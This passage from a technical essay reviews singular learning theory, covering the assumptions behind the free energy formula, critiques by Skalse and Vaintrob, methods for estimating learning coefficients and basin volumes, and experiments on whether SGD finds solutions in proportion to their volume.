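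The loss must also be analytic, as Hironaka's theorem requires. Networks with smooth units such as tanh can meet this condition. A ReLU has a kink where it switches on, so its output isn't an analytic function of the weights, and the theorem doesn't directly apply. A loss can also be smooth without being analytic. For example, exp(−1/w²), set to 0 at w = 0, is smooth everywhere, but its low-loss interval shrinks more slowly than any positive power of the tolerance, so no positive λ describes it. Such a loss is unlikely to arise in practice, and smooth units can approximate ReLUs closely, so this assumption seems the least troublesome.

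The prior density has to be positive at the solution, because a density of zero there can change the exponent λ. For the loss w², a prior density proportional to the distance from zero raises λ from 1/2 to 1. The usual bell-shaped distribution of starting weights is positive everywhere, but it can still be very small at a particular solution. Moving a weight from zero to one standard deviation away lowers its log density by half a nat. If a solution needs 400 weights at that distance, they lower its log prior density by 200 nats relative to a rival that has them at zero.

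In the formula, those 200 nats belong to the constant term, which is negligible only when n is large enough. In the example with unequal losses, the switch still happens, but a constant of this size shifts the critical sample size from 54,500 to about 31,800 or 76,200, depending on which solution it favors. When the losses are equal, the same constant can reverse the prediction. A λ advantage of 5 amounts to only 69 nats at a million examples and would need more than 10¹⁷ examples to exceed 200 nats.

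Differences in width can have the same effect as the prior. If one solution is twice as wide as its rival in each of 100 directions, it has 2¹⁰⁰ times the volume, which cancels odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 against it. Against the shallow loss 10⁻⁶w² from the previous section, w⁴ gains the larger posterior weight only after about 9 × 10¹¹ examples. Leaving out the constant is therefore most dangerous when the goals being compared fit equally well, because there is no difference in loss to outweigh it.

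There is some evidence that the constant matters at realistic sizes. When Filan asked about the effect of the starting distribution, Murfet said that the constant contributed by the prior was "not insignificant" in his group's experiments on a small network. The log log n term is usually minor by comparison. At a million examples, raising the multiplicity from 1 to 2 multiplies a region's weight by about 14. But Murfet said that in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units, the multiplicity rises and falls with depth and can become large.

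### The infinite-data objection

Skalse argues that results for unlimited data don't explain why neural networks do well with so little data. In his example, a network with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 training images can express many functions that fit those images but do badly on new ones, yet training usually finds a function that does well. Classical learning theory already guarantees good test performance for a broad class of learners once they have enough data. He thinks the explanation for small datasets depends on how the architecture maps parameters to functions, which singular learning theory leaves out.

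Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, disputed part of this in a comment that another reader posted under the essay. The learning coefficient depends on the prior, the true distribution and the map from parameters to functions, so the theory doesn't ignore the map. The λ/n result also describes the average case, while the classical guarantees cover the worst case and depend only on the class of functions. He agreed that most people in deep learning want to know about something else, such as how SGD behaves on finite datasets.

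Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than examples can generalize at all. For example, if Skalse's network were a regular model, λ would be 250,000 and λ/n would be 5 nats per image, more than the 2.3-nat loss from guessing among ten digits at random. With a λ of 500, λ/n would be 0.01. Nobody has shown that the formula is accurate at these values, but they illustrate how degeneracy can make a parameter count misleading. Murfet treated why actual networks have low learning coefficients on natural data as a separate question, and he agreed that the theory doesn't answer it. Skalse accepted that the theorems are true and non-trivial, so by the end they disagreed mainly about how much the theorems matter for deep learning.

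Murfet answered that only experiments can show how large n has to be for the large-n formula to be accurate. The formula had worked better than he expected at fairly small n in a toy network, and he left open whether it would work for large language models. This is a reasonable defense of using the formula, since physicists and statisticians often apply large-n approximations successfully at moderate n, but it doesn't support relying on the formula in a network where nobody has checked it.

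Dmitry Vaintrob makes a more specific objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The theorem assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed while n grows, but real networks have enormous numbers of parameters. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee the formula's accuracy grows exponentially with some power of the parameter count. Vaintrob grants that such worst cases often don't arise in practice.

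The degeneracy also has to be exact. If c² is 0.001 in the earlier loss c²w² + w⁴, the exponent stays near 1/4 until n approaches a million, so the limiting λ of 1/2 is wrong for 10,000 examples. Vaintrob expects such small imperfections almost everywhere in real networks.

One of Vaintrob's examples is a two-layer linear network trained to match a target matrix. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it acts in different independent directions. Singular learning theory predicts extra degeneracy if some of the target's singular values are exactly zero and the rest are clearly above zero. In trained networks, however, the values tend to fall off gradually, roughly as i^(−α) for the i-th largest, with α between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the thousandth value is still 6% of the first, so there is no natural cutoff below which to treat the values as zero. Vaintrob says that no cutoff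 gives even the leading behavior of the free energy correctly, though he leaves out most of the calculation.

His other example is modular addition, where he reports that a different theory predicts the Bayesian result accurately by treating each neuron as a random draw from a common distribution. The leading part of the free energy is a fixed amount per neuron and doesn't come from a basin around any one solution. This is a more serious problem for the volume argument than the small imperfections and the missing gap. Those undermine the use of λ log n, but one could still compare two solutions by their actual volumes at the tolerance that n examples allow. If the posterior weight comes from a vast number of arrangements of neurons, measuring the neighborhood of one trained network may miss most of the volume that its kind of solution occupies.

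## How are learning coefficients and basin volumes measured in a trained network?

Researchers measure the neighborhood of a trained network in two main ways. One method estimates the learning coefficient, λ, by running a noisy version of gradient descent from the trained weights and recording how much the loss rises. The other estimates the basin volume by moving the weights in random directions until the network's outputs change by a set amount. The first method has matched exact values in tests, but only in networks without nonlinear units. The second gives a lower bound that may be far below the true volume.

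### Estimating λ from the average loss

Lau and colleagues start from the free energy formula. If the free energy of the region around a solution w* were available, subtracting nL_n(w*) and dividing by log n would give an estimate of λ. But the free energy is an integral over every parameter, and nobody can compute it directly for a large network. They therefore rely on a result of Watanabe's about a tempered posterior, in which the factor exp(−nL_n(w)) becomes exp(−nβL_n(w)). The number β is the inverse temperature, and a smaller β lets the weights reach higher losses. If β is 1/log n, the average of nL_n(w) over this posterior matches the free energy to leading order. The estimate is then

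λ̂ = nβ · [E L_n(w) − L_n(w*)],

where E is the average over the tempered posterior near w*.

This works because of the volume law. If the volume below an excess loss ε is proportional to ε^λ, the amount of parameter space with an excess close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The posterior weights this by exp(−nβε), which makes the average excess exactly λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average by nβ gives λ. For example, with 50,000 training examples, nβ is about 4,620, so if a network's loss rises by 0.02 on average, its estimated λ is about 92.

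The average requires samples from the posterior, which are generated by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a form of gradient descent with added noise. The full posterior also covers other solutions, so Lau and colleagues add a penalty of (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² to keep the samples near w*.

1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Draw a random batch of training examples and record its loss.
3. Change the weights by (η/2) · [−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)], where η is the step size and ∇L(w) is the gradient of the batch loss. The first term moves the weights downhill, and the second pulls them back toward w*.
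4. Add Gaussian noise with variance η to each weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times. Discard the early losses, average the rest, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

The noise keeps the weights from settling at a minimum, and their average loss is higher where more directions are steep.

The result depends on several settings. The values below are those that Lau and colleagues recommend or used in their tests on linear networks.

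| Setting | Value | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization γ | 1 to 10 | Samples can drift to a region of lower loss | The pull toward w* drowns out the loss |
| Step size η | 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ | The sampler doesn't settle, and λ̂ is too low | λ̂ is too high, or the weights overflow |
| Number of steps | 10,000 to 50,000 | λ̂ is too low | Only computing time is lost |

They consider the step size the most important setting, and they choose it using a check from a more exact sampler, which accepts or rejects each step according to its numerical error. Their own sampler accepts every step, but they calculate what the acceptance probability would have been and aim for an average between 0.90 and 0.95. They also check that the recorded loss has stopped rising, since even a slow upward drift can mean that λ̂ is much too low.

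The step size and the number of steps also affect which region the sampler explores. Lau and colleagues used 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷ with γ = 1 in one set of experiments. Noise causes almost all the movement of a weight that has no effect on the loss, so such a weight typically drifts by √(3,000 × 2 × 10⁻⁷), or about 0.024. The pull toward w* would let it spread to a distance of about 1, but that would take around ten million steps. In such a run, γ hardly matters for the least constrained weights, which stay near w* because the chain is short.

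### Checks against known values

Deep linear networks are the main test of the estimator, because Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for their learning coefficients in 2024. Such a network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, so it computes the same function as a single matrix. Its solutions are highly degenerate because many combinations of matrices have the same product.

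A network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs has 200 weights. A regular model with that many parameters would have a λ of 100. By Aoyagi's formula, the network's λ is 50 if the target matrix has full rank, 47 if it has rank 5, and 37.5 if it is zero. The coefficient is lowest for the target with the least structure, even though the architecture is the same.

Lau and colleagues generated random linear networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to about 100 million parameters, and report results from 545 of them. The weights overflowed in some runs, and the largest class has 54 networks, compared with about 100 in most of the others. The estimates of the learning coefficient λ closely followed the theoretical values. Because the exact minimum is unknown in practice, the researchers also trained networks with SGD and measured λ at the solutions it found, and the estimates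 remained accurate.

Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among all the best solutions, while the estimator measures the coefficient at one of them. Lau and colleagues didn't expect the two values to differ much in linear networks, but they couldn't rule it out. *From Global to Local* (2025) addresses this by calculating exact local coefficients for two kinds of solution, one constructed to have the smallest coefficient and one more typical. The calculation for typical solutions is the main obstacle to extending this test to larger networks.

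Using small batches instead of the whole dataset could also introduce errors. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports nearly identical results from the two approaches in small ReLU networks. This supports using batches, but it doesn't show that either result equals the true λ.

Nobody knows the exact λ of a realistic nonlinear network, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between similar networks and giving their absolute values little weight. They did this with ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) all led to lower estimates and better test accuracy. Most of these networks had a training loss close to zero, so the training loss alone couldn't distinguish them. Lau and colleagues kept the sampler's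 settings the same within each set of experiments. They removed negative and diverging estimates by hand and say that these were rare.

### What the estimator measures in large networks

An estimate of λ can be negative, even though the true value never is, if the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than the starting point. Either training hadn't reached a minimum, or the sampler moved into a different region with lower loss. Smaller steps, shorter chains or a larger γ reduce the risk, but each can also prevent the sampler from exploring the neighborhood properly.

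Researchers also use the same localized sampling midway through training, even though the network is usually not at a minimum then. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) treat the neighborhood of each checkpoint as its own small Bayesian model. This is a reasonable way to compare checkpoints, but the volume law assumes a minimum, so the resulting estimates may not equal the law's exponent.

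The largest network with a reported λ estimate by 2026 appears to be a 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, credit this work to Urdshals and colleagues, who use a version of SGLD that adapts the step size to each weight. Ji, Wang and Sun also mention a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' outputs, but don't specify whether that work involved λ estimates or a related technique.

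In a network this large, the sampler may measure the wrong region. Ji and colleagues found that, with the usual settings, the sampler moved each weight in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia by several times its typical magnitude and changed the model's predictions. When the localization was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected the localizing prior and carried almost no information about the loss.

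For a loss that is quadratic around w*, they give a formula for what the estimator returns once it has settled. If h_i is the curvature in direction i, then

λ̂ = ½ · Σ nβh_i / (nβh_i + γ).

A direction adds 1/2 to the estimate if its curvature is far above γ/(nβ), and almost nothing if its curvature is far below. With γ = 1 and 50,000 examples, this threshold is about 0.0002. The estimate is therefore a soft count of the directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold determined by the sampler's settings.

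The choice would matter little if the curvatures fell into two well-separated groups, one steep and one flat. Ji and colleagues computed the curvatures for each of the model's 144 components (attention heads and MLP blocks) on a bracket-matching task and found no such gap. In the upper part of the range they tested, lowering the threshold by a factor of 100 made the number of curvatures above it about 15 times as large. Vaintrob described a similar lack of a gap in linear networks. An estimate of λ for a large model is therefore hard to interpret without the settings used to produce it.

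They also checked how much the loss differed from a quadratic within the region where predictions stayed the same. At one intermediate setting, the leading correction changed the estimate by only 0.03% for the typical component. The argument for using λ instead of curvature depends on directions where the loss isn't quadratic, such as those where it grows as w⁴, and these directions contributed very little here. The result covers one model and one artificial task, and it uses the KL divergence from the model's own predictions instead of the training loss. Still, estimates in large models may mostly measure ordinary curvature, though more carefully than older flatness measures did.

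### Measuring volume along random directions

The second method goes back to Huang and colleagues, who in 2020 defined a basin as the region around a minimum where the loss stays below a cutoff. Scherlis and Belrose showed that the earlier estimator measures a star-shaped region, meaning that the straight line from the trained network to any point in the region stays inside it. The estimator therefore leaves out low-loss networks that can only be reached along a curved path.

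Scherlis and Belrose also replaced the loss with the average KL divergence from the trained network's outputs. This divergence is zero at the trained network, whether or not training reached a minimum, and computing it requires no correct labels. It is also a stricter criterion than the loss, because the region excludes networks that have the same loss but give different outputs.

To measure the region, they pick a random direction u and find the distance r(u) at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. They do this by binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains the boundary. In a network with N parameters, the volume is

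V = B_N · E[r(u)^N],

where B_N is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in N dimensions and E is the average over all directions. In two dimensions this is π times the average squared radius, which is the usual way to calculate an area in polar coordinates.

Such a volume can be infinite, as Dinh and colleagues showed. Scherlis and Belrose ran into this problem with a handwritten-digit classifier. Several pixels were blank in every image they used for the measurement, so the weights attached to those pixels had no effect on the output. They therefore weight each point by its probability density under the Gaussian distribution from which the starting weights are drawn. The result is the probability that randomly drawn starting weights would already behave like the trained network.

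### Why random directions underestimate the volume

The formula is exact for an average over all directions, but a feasible sample of directions almost always gives too small a volume. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid that extends a distance of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball with a radius of 10, the geometric mean. But a random direction in a space with millions of dimensions has a component along nearly every axis, and the short axes limit the distance to the boundary to about 1.41 in almost every direction.

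With 3.4 million parameters, the estimate from a typical direction is too small by a factor of (10/1.41)^3,400,000, or about 2.9 million orders of magnitude. Taking the best of 100 directions would recover only about 1,400 of those orders of magnitude. Most of the true average comes from rare directions that lie almost entirely along the long axes, and no practical sample would include one.

Because the estimator is correct on average and can't be negative, the probability that it overestimates the volume by m orders of magnitude or more is at most 10^(−m). Scherlis and Belrose can therefore treat each result as a lower bound on the volume. When two methods give different results, the larger one is almost certainly closer to the truth.

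To improve the estimate, they use importance sampling, which means sampling flat directions more often and then correcting for the uneven sampling. To identify directions that are likely to be flat, they use the running average of each weight's squared gradient that Adam, a popular variant of SGD, already keeps. A weight with small squared gradients usually lies along a flat direction, so they stretch the random directions along such weights. In the ellipsoid example, stretching the random directions a hundred times as much along the long axes as along the short ones would be equivalent to sampling a ball evenly, so every sampled direction would give the exact volume.

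Real regions don't line up so neatly with individual weights. In the digit classifier, Adam's statistics worked about as well as the curvature of each weight taken separately, and both gave much larger volumes than plain random directions. The full matrix of second derivatives, which would be ideal for an ellipsoid, gave almost no improvement. This surprised Scherlis and Belrose, who suggest that the flattest directions at the network may not quite match the longest directions of the region.

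The underestimate can also affect which of two networks appears to have the larger basin. The distance in a typical direction depends on the average curvature, which a few steep directions can dominate. In the ellipsoid, the typical distance is 1.41, so a ball with a radius of 1.5 would look larger even though its volume is far smaller. Scherlis and Belrose also worried that a sophisticated correction might suit one network better than another, so they report results both with and without it.

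### Results on three networks

The digit classifier has 4,810 parameters, few enough to compare several corrections with 3,000 directions each. Even for a network this small, the overall estimate was almost identical to the largest single sample.

The second network was a version of ConvNeXt, an image classifier, with 3.4 million parameters. Scherlis and Belrose compared two copies trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one in the usual way and "poisoned" the other by adding a term to its loss that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of images. Both reached a low loss on the ordinary training images, but the poisoned copy did worse on new images.

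The poisoned network ended with a smaller volume than the normal one, both with and without the correction from Adam. The difference appeared on held-out images and on the ordinary training images, where both networks behaved well. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when its performance on new images also began to diverge from its performance on the poison set. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the extra term at first only held back learning, and that the network later used more of its capacity to fit the poison.

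Huang and colleagues found the same pattern on two other classification problems, using incorrectly labeled examples as the poison. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, extended the result to CIFAR-10 and to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used the earlier estimator with 500 random directions and defined the region by a training loss below 0.1. Adding mislabeled examples equal to about 3% of the training set was enough to shrink the volume noticeably, though in some CIFAR-10 runs a small amount of poison didn't shrink it. The trends were the same with only 50 directions, so they don't depend on a few unusual directions.

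Networks with smaller volumes can also generalize better. Fan and colleagues also trained some networks on a small set of correctly labeled data and others on a larger correctly labeled set that included it, then measured all the volumes using only the small set. The networks trained on the larger set had smaller volumes and generalized much better. Fitting extra examples constrains a network whether the labels are right or wrong, so a small volume is better evidence that a network satisfies additional constraints than that it has learned something undesirable.

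The third network was Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the probability of randomly drawing a network within 0.01 nats of it is about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). The denominator has about 360 million digits, or 11.6 digits (about 39 bits) per parameter.

This much precision is implausible. Suppose a weight lies one standard deviation from zero under the starting distribution. The values that round to the same 32-bit number as this weight hold about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of that distribution's probability, which corresponds to 7.5 digits. Such rounding very likely changes the model's outputs by less than 0.01 nats, in which case a network with weights of this size should need no more than about 7.5 digits per parameter.

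The most obvious reason for the excess is that the volume was underestimated, since each order of magnitude missing from the volume adds a digit. Training may also have moved some weights far from their starting distribution. A weight four standard deviations from zero adds about 3.5 digits just because the prior density there is low, and those digits would be a real part of the answer, not a measurement error.

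The strict cutoff explains less, since loosening it tenfold in the measurements removed only about half a digit per parameter. At that rate, a cutoff of 1 nat would still leave 10.6 digits per parameter. Identical copies of the network elsewhere in parameter space also explain very little. The units in a hidden layer of 1,000 can be arranged in about 10^2,568 orders, but even dozens of such layers would account for less than a thousandth of the 360 million digits.

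The absolute figure is therefore much less useful than comparisons between networks with the same architecture. Even those comparisons are reliable only if the difference in volume is larger than the difference in estimation error. Fan and colleagues argue that this condition holds in their experiments. That is plausible when one network was deliberately poisoned, but less certain for two ordinary solutions that differ more subtly.

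### Rate and size

The local learning coefficient λ measures how fast the local volume shrinks as the loss tolerance decreases, so it can rank two solutions differently than the volume itself does. For example, the earlier loss w⁴ has a lower λ than 10⁻⁶w² but a smaller volume at a tolerance of 10⁻⁸.

In principle, measuring the volume at several cutoffs would also give λ, the slope of log volume against log cutoff. Scherlis and Belrose found a slope close to N/2 for Pythia 31M, and a similar result for ConvNeXt at cutoffs between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻². This is the slope of a regular model, in which every parameter matters. Estimates with SGLD are lower. Scherlis and Belrose suggest two explanations: the KL divergence is less degenerate than the training loss, and the Gaussian weighting limits the contribution of flat directions.

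The sampling method could also produce this slope. Nearly every random direction has some component along a curved axis, so the divergence along that direction grows with the square of the distance, and the radius at which it reaches the cutoff grows with the square root of the cutoff. Raising that radius to the power N gives a slope of N/2, however many of the parameters are free. The free parameters would show up only in a direction that lay almost entirely among them, and such directions are too rare to appear in a sample.

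This effect might be large for ConvNeXt. The measurement used 1,024 images in ten classes. The ten probabilities for each image add up to 1, so only nine are free, and the network's outputs contain 9,216 free numbers in all. Ji and colleagues prove that λ is half the number of independent constraints that the outputs place on the weights, provided this number is constant near the trained weights. On that condition, λ is at most 4,608, whereas N/2 is 1.7 million. The measured slope is therefore weak evidence that ConvNeXt has little degeneracy.

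Scherlis and Belrose name thermodynamic integration as a slower way to check their volume estimates. The technique comes from physics, and *Turning intractable counting into sampling* (2015) describes its use on packings of particles. The logarithm of a volume is hard to measure directly, but small changes in it are easier to measure. One therefore starts with a region of known volume, transforms it gradually into the region of interest, and adds up the changes in log volume along the way.

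For a neural network, the known starting point can be the Gaussian prior around w*. Raising β from 0 to 1 gradually turns this prior into the local posterior, and the free energy changes by

n · ∫ E_β[L_n(w)] dβ, taken from β = 0 to β = 1,

where E_β is the average at inverse temperature β. This is the same kind of average that the λ estimator uses, but at a whole series of temperatures instead of one. The sum includes the constant term that λ leaves out, so it can compare the posterior weights of two solutions directly. A similar calculation with the KL divergence would give the local volume.

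The sampling takes a lot of computation because the sampler has to settle at every temperature, and the least constrained weights settle very slowly. Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017) explain in *Perspective* that a basin in physics consists of all the points from which steepest descent leads to the same minimum, so checking whether a single point belongs to it requires a complete minimization. For a neighborhood defined by a loss or KL cutoff, one evaluation of the network is enough. Scherlis and Belrose left checking their volume estimates to future work, and they say it is still unclear how close the estimates are to the true volumes.

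## Does gradient descent find solutions in proportion to their volume?

Even an exact measurement of volume would predict what a network learns only if training finds larger solutions more often. Experiments have tested two claims about this. The first is that random networks that fit the training data do about as well on new data as trained networks. The second, which the volume argument about goals needs, is that gradient descent reaches each particular solution about as often as its volume implies.

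If training found every solution in proportion to its volume, random and trained networks would generalize equally well on average. But equal average generalization wouldn't prove that training finds solutions in proportion to their volume, because two methods can both reach 95% test accuracy while making their errors on different images.

### Versions of the volume hypothesis

Scherlis and Belrose use a simple bowl-shaped loss to show why training probably doesn't sample from the posterior, contrary to the strong version of the hypothesis. Suppose the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1 in each of two directions, and the loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 4 in the other. With very small steps, gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum in each direction by e^(−ht), where h is the curvature and t is the number of steps times the step size. At t = 3,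 the standard deviation is 0.05 in the flatter direction and 0.000006 in the steeper one, a ratio of about 8,100. The posterior would be only about twice as wide in the flatter direction, and the mismatch grows with more training.

All these runs still end in the same valley, so the mismatch doesn't affect which of two valleys training reaches. Under the weaker version, only the probability of reaching each valley has to be proportional to its basin's share of the prior.

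Without noise, gradient descent finds solutions in proportion to the volume of their catchments by definition, since a run ends in a valley exactly when it starts in that valley's catchment, the whole region that drains into it. But the learning coefficient and the volume estimates describe only the valley's low-loss floor, so the volume argument also needs valleys with larger floors to have larger catchments.

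Even with a single weight, how often gradient descent finds a solution can differ from that solution's share of the volume. Suppose the weight starts anywhere between −1 and 1 with equal probability, and a ridge in the loss at 0.6 separates two valleys of equal depth. The left valley contains 80% of the starting points, but its floor is only 0.02 wide. The right valley contains the other 20% and has a floor 0.2 wide. Gradient descent ends in the left valley four times as often, although the posterior probability of the right valley is about ten times higher.

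Scherlis and Belrose also give a version that allows training to be somewhat unfair. For two regions A and B with low training loss, they write

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log (volume ratio) + log (density ratio),

where P is the probability that training ends in a region, and volume means prior probability. A region's density is P divided by its volume, so it measures how much training has concentrated probability there. At the start of training the density ratio is 1. The hypothesis is that the volume term remains the larger of the two even at the end.

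In the ridge example, the volume ratio favors the right valley by a factor of 10 and the density ratio favors the left one by a factor of 40, so the hypothesis fails. But if A had 10³⁰ times the volume of B and training favored B by a density ratio of 10¹⁰, A would still be 10²⁰ times as likely as B. This version of the hypothesis suits the argument about goals best, because it only requires the volume ratio to exceed the bias of training.

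### Noise and time

Under some conditions, SGD's noise would make it sample from a posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) compares SGD to Langevin dynamics, the process behind the sampler that estimates λ. If SGD's noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point, the two would match, and SGD would sample a posterior at a temperature T that depends on the strength of the noise. At T = 1, it would end in each minimum with a probability proportional to the evidence for that minimum, which is its total posterior weight. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) makes a related argument about behavior near a single optimum. With a constant step size, SGD moves toward the optimum and then bounces around it with a stable distribution, which the right settings can bring close to the posterior.

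A temperature T other than 1 would replace n with n/T in the free energy formula, which would change the size of the preference for degenerate solutions but not its direction. At T = 100, the earlier 69-nat lead from a λ advantage of 5 at a million examples would shrink to 46 nats.

Uneven noise causes a more serious problem. Scherlis and Belrose note that in practice the noise is stronger in steeper directions. In the bowl with curvatures of 1 and 4, noise of equal strength in all directions would eventually spread the weights twice as far in the flatter direction, which matches the posterior. If the noise variance is instead proportional to the curvature, the weights spread equally in both directions, and their distribution no longer reflects the shape of the low-loss region. The effect on the choice between valleys is harder to predict. Strong noise might drive training out of steep valleys,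 which would favor flat ones by more than their volume implies.

Langevin dynamics reaches the correct proportions only after it has had time to move between valleys, and Scherlis and Belrose consider this mixing time unrealistically long for deep networks. At T = 1, the wait to cross a ridge of height Δ grows roughly as e^(nΔ), where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, a ridge only 0.001 nats high multiplies the wait by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. SGD may have a higher temperature, which would shorten the wait, and some valleys may connect without a ridge. But a run that can't cross a ridge stays in the valley it settled in early.

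*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of which basin has the most posterior probability from when SGD moves there. It uses the learning coefficient for the first question and treats the second as a matter of optimization.

Training can also spend a long time near a degenerate point that isn't a solution. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights and should return 1 for the input 1, so its loss is (ab − 1)². If both weights start at 0.01, gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 needs about 200 steps to bring them to 0.5. With three weights and a loss of (abc − 1)², it needs about 4,900. The gradient near zero is much smaller in the deeper network because each weight's effect depends on the product of the other two. A run that stopped after 2,000 steps would still be close to zero,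 where the loss is nearly 1 and the posterior has almost no probability mass.

### Counting the functions that SGD finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) provide the most direct evidence on how often training finds particular solutions, in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped after the first pass with no training errors. They counted two networks as the same function if the networks gave identical answers on 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions that fit the training data.

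They repeated the training a million times from random starting weights and compared the results with a million samples from an approximate posterior. Drawing random networks until one fit 10,000 images would have been impossible, so they used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that exactly matches random networks with infinitely wide layers.

The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and the Bayesian sampler, and their frequencies typically agreed within a factor of ten. The 913 functions found by both methods made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian sampler.

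If each frequency can be off by a factor of ten, the ratio between two of them can be off by a factor of a hundred. A function with thousands of times the posterior probability of another should therefore still appear more often under SGD, at least in this setting. Mingard and colleagues could check this only for functions common enough to appear in a million runs. They estimated that posterior probabilities vary by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and conjectured that SGD follows the same pattern for the rarer functions.

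The agreement held fairly well across other tasks and architectures, including convolutional networks that classified pictures of clothing and a recurrent network that classified 45,000 film reviews. It also held for several variants of SGD, such as Adam, though the results differed slightly between variants. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that methods like Adam may generalize worse because they partly undo the larger volume that an architecture gives to simple functions.

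Mingard and colleagues also tested the neural tangent kernel, an approximation of gradient descent with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. The functions it produced accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's runs, so it predicted SGD less well than the Bayesian sampler did. They suspected that the infinitely small steps were the cause, but had no firm explanation.

The result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than the figure of 10³⁰ possible functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that some test images were much harder than others and that errors on different images were nearly independent. A function's frequency is therefore roughly the product of 100 probabilities, one for each image. If the same images are hard for both SGD and the Bayesian sampler, their frequencies will agree for a great many functions. The test images also came from the same source as the training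 images, so the agreement is little evidence of what happens on out-of-distribution inputs, where different goals can lead to different behavior.

The posterior in this comparison is also an approximation. Peleg and Hein (2024) object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that it relies on infinite width, which practical networks don't have. Wang and Murfet cite the result as support for the idea that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favors, but they call this a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

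### Guess & Check

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) avoided the approximation by sampling real networks. Their method, Guess & Check, draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 and repeats until the network classifies all the training examples correctly, so its only bias is toward solutions that occupy more volume. Networks found by this method and by another optimizer that doesn't use gradients had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD.

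They also showed that bad solutions exist even when SGD doesn't find them. In a toy example from their conference slides, SGD with a poisoned loss fit all 11 training points but failed on five test points. Ordinary training didn't find such networks, which they attributed to good solutions filling much more of parameter space.

Guess & Check works only with very little data, because in a two-class task each added example halves the chance that a random function classifies them all correctly. That chance is 1 in 65,536 for 16 examples and about 1 in 10³⁰ for 100.

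Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with LeNet, a small convolutional network. With each method, they collected 2,000 networks that correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, the range Chiang and colleagues had used, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and Guess & Check reached 82.8%. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while Guess & Check stayed about the same.

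The scale of the weights doesn't affect Guess & Check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number scales both outputs of these networks equally and leaves the predicted class unchanged. But it does affect SGD, because large weights give large outputs, which make the loss tiny once every training image is on the correct side of the boundary. The gradients then almost vanish and training effectively stops, often with the images only just on the correct side. Peleg and Hein concluded that the earlier experiment had compared random networks with poorly trained ones.

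The gap between 82.8% and 96.3% counts against both claims in this setting. Random networks generalized much worse than trained ones. SGD also can't have found solutions in proportion to their volume, because accurate networks were far more common among those it found than among the random networks that fit the training data.

Lower training loss doesn't fully explain why networks trained with SGD have higher test accuracy than those found by Guess & Check. Guess & Check accepts networks that barely classify the training images correctly, while SGD continues to lower the loss, so a fair comparison needs random networks with an equally low loss. Since scaling up the weights lowers the loss without changing any classification, Peleg and Hein first divided each network's outputs by an estimate of their sensitivity to the input. After full training, the normalized losses of the SGD and random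 networks were too different to compare. After a single pass through the data, the losses were in the same range, and SGD still had higher test accuracy at similar losses. A stricter loss threshold for accepting random networks might narrow the gap.

A stricter threshold may also help explain why Mingard and colleagues found closer agreement. Their main comparison required the Bayesian sampler to match numerical targets of +1 and −1, which is more demanding than being on the correct side of the boundary. They also used 10,000 images instead of 16, which rules out many more of the functions that generalize badly. No experiment here varied these differences one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

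### Width and depth

If a network's architecture explained its ability to generalize, changing its size should affect random and trained networks alike. Peleg and Hein found that adding layers made both kinds of network generalize worse, but widening the layers improved networks trained with SGD and left random networks mostly unaffected. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD, which found solutions that kept the training images farther from the decision boundary. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width also helped Guess & Check, but Peleg and Hein argue that the way Chiang and colleagues normalized the loss is unsuitable for comparing networks of different widths.

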